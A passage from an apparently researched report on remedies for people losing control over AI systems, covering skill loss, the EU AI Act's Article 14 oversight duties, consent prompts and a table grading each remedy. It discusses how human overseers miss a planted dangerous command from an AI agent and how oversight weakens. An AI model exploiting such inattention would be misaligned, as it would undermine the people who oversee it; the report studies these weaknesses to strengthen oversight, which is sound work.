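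The pilots took the test once and had no extra practice programme afterwards, so the study can't show whether practice restores lost skill. The Norwegian colonoscopy study followed doctors after AI assistance ended, but it found no clear decline to recover from. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI and rotation between assisted and unassisted versions of a task, but they don't measure the effect of either. Practice is therefore a plausible but untested remedy for lost skill. A convincing study would recruit people whose unassisted performance had dropped, give a random half of them regular practice and test everyone again.

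### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act legally requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and to stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

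These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. Their effect is therefore untested. They also wouldn't normally cover a general assistant that answers a bookkeeper's clients, because that isn't a high-risk use under the Act.

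Article 14 mostly concerns what an overseer is able to do. It requires information and a stop button, which are necessary, but an organisation can supply both without anyone paying attention. Anthropic's testers could see the dangerous command and refuse it, and they were paid for the work, but they blocked it 13.6% of the time. Mitchell and colleagues similarly criticise governance frameworks in general for setting out what overseers must do but including little about whether anyone could do it at every decision.

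Training staff about over-trust may satisfy the requirement that they stay aware of it, but attention can fade within an afternoon. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, the Act requires two people to confirm a match separately, but adding people helps less than it might seem. If two reviewers each caught 13.6% of dangerous commands independently, together they would catch about 25%, or less if the same commands fooled both of them.

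A legal duty could address overseers' attention more directly if it covered results. Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch. A regulator could ask organisations to plant errors and report what share their overseers catch, although organisations would then have a reason to make the planted errors easy to spot.

### What the remedies cost

Apple's prompt took users little effort but cost app makers revenue. Advertisers paid 51% more for an ad shown to an American user they could track, so Kraft and colleagues estimate that app makers' advertising revenue from Apple users fell by about 21% in the United States and by an average of about 15% across all 19 countries studied. Users may see fewer free apps or more intrusive advertising as a result. Regulators have also treated the prompt as a competition problem. PPC Land reports that France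 fined Apple €150 million and Italy fined it about €98.6 million, partly because app makers had to ask users twice for overlapping consent.

Asking twice also adds to consent fatigue, in which people get so many requests that they stop reading them. Some app makers showed an extra screen before Apple's prompt to explain why they were about to ask. Each extra request may be reasonable by itself but still make people less attentive to the next one. Requests meant to prevent a gradual loss of control can therefore become another series of small steps that people accept without reading.

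Remedies for inattention take up the user's own time. Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant drafts 40 replies a day, one in 200 contains an error that would cost her $100, and deciding first raises the share of errors she catches from 40% to 60%. That saves her an average of $4 a day. But if deciding first takes 30 seconds per reply, it uses 20 minutes a day, worth $10 at $30 an hour, so she would be right to refuse. If all the errors occur in the four replies a day that mention money, she can save the same $4 by deciding first on only those, which takes two minutes, worth $1.

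Many people will also prefer the AI default, and a remedy that reverses it for everyone can take away their control, as the original default did to other users. Most Firefox users left every AI function on, some of them certainly because they like the translations. The fairest remedies leave the choice open and present it to people once, when they can judge it.

### Which part of control each remedy reaches

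| Remedy | Part of control | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's tracking prompt | Settings | Reversed for the advertising identifier, while other tracking continued |
| Chrome's removal of unused notification permissions | Settings | Reversed, according to Google's own tests |
| Android's automatic reset | Settings | Slowed |
| European choice screens for search | Settings | No effect, with little mismatch to correct |
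| European choice screens for browsers | Settings | Reversed for a small minority |
| Firefox's AI off switch | Settings, including for future functions | Untested |
| Recall's change to opt-in | Settings | Untested, because it came before a loss |
| Planted threats with practice and feedback | Attention | Reversed in the laboratory, untested for AI agents |
| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | Attention | Slowed in experiments |
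| Reviewing plans and batches | Attention | Untested |
| Regular practice without the system | Ability to take over | Untested |
| Article 14 of the AI Act | Ability to take over, and some of the knowledge that attention needs | Untested until it applies |

Outside the laboratory, all the measured recoveries have been in settings, which a company can change for millions of people in one update and check the next day. Attention and skill have to recover in each person separately. If the bookkeeper goes back to approving every message, her settings will be as strict as they were in the summer of 2026, but she could still approve the next hundred messages without reading them.
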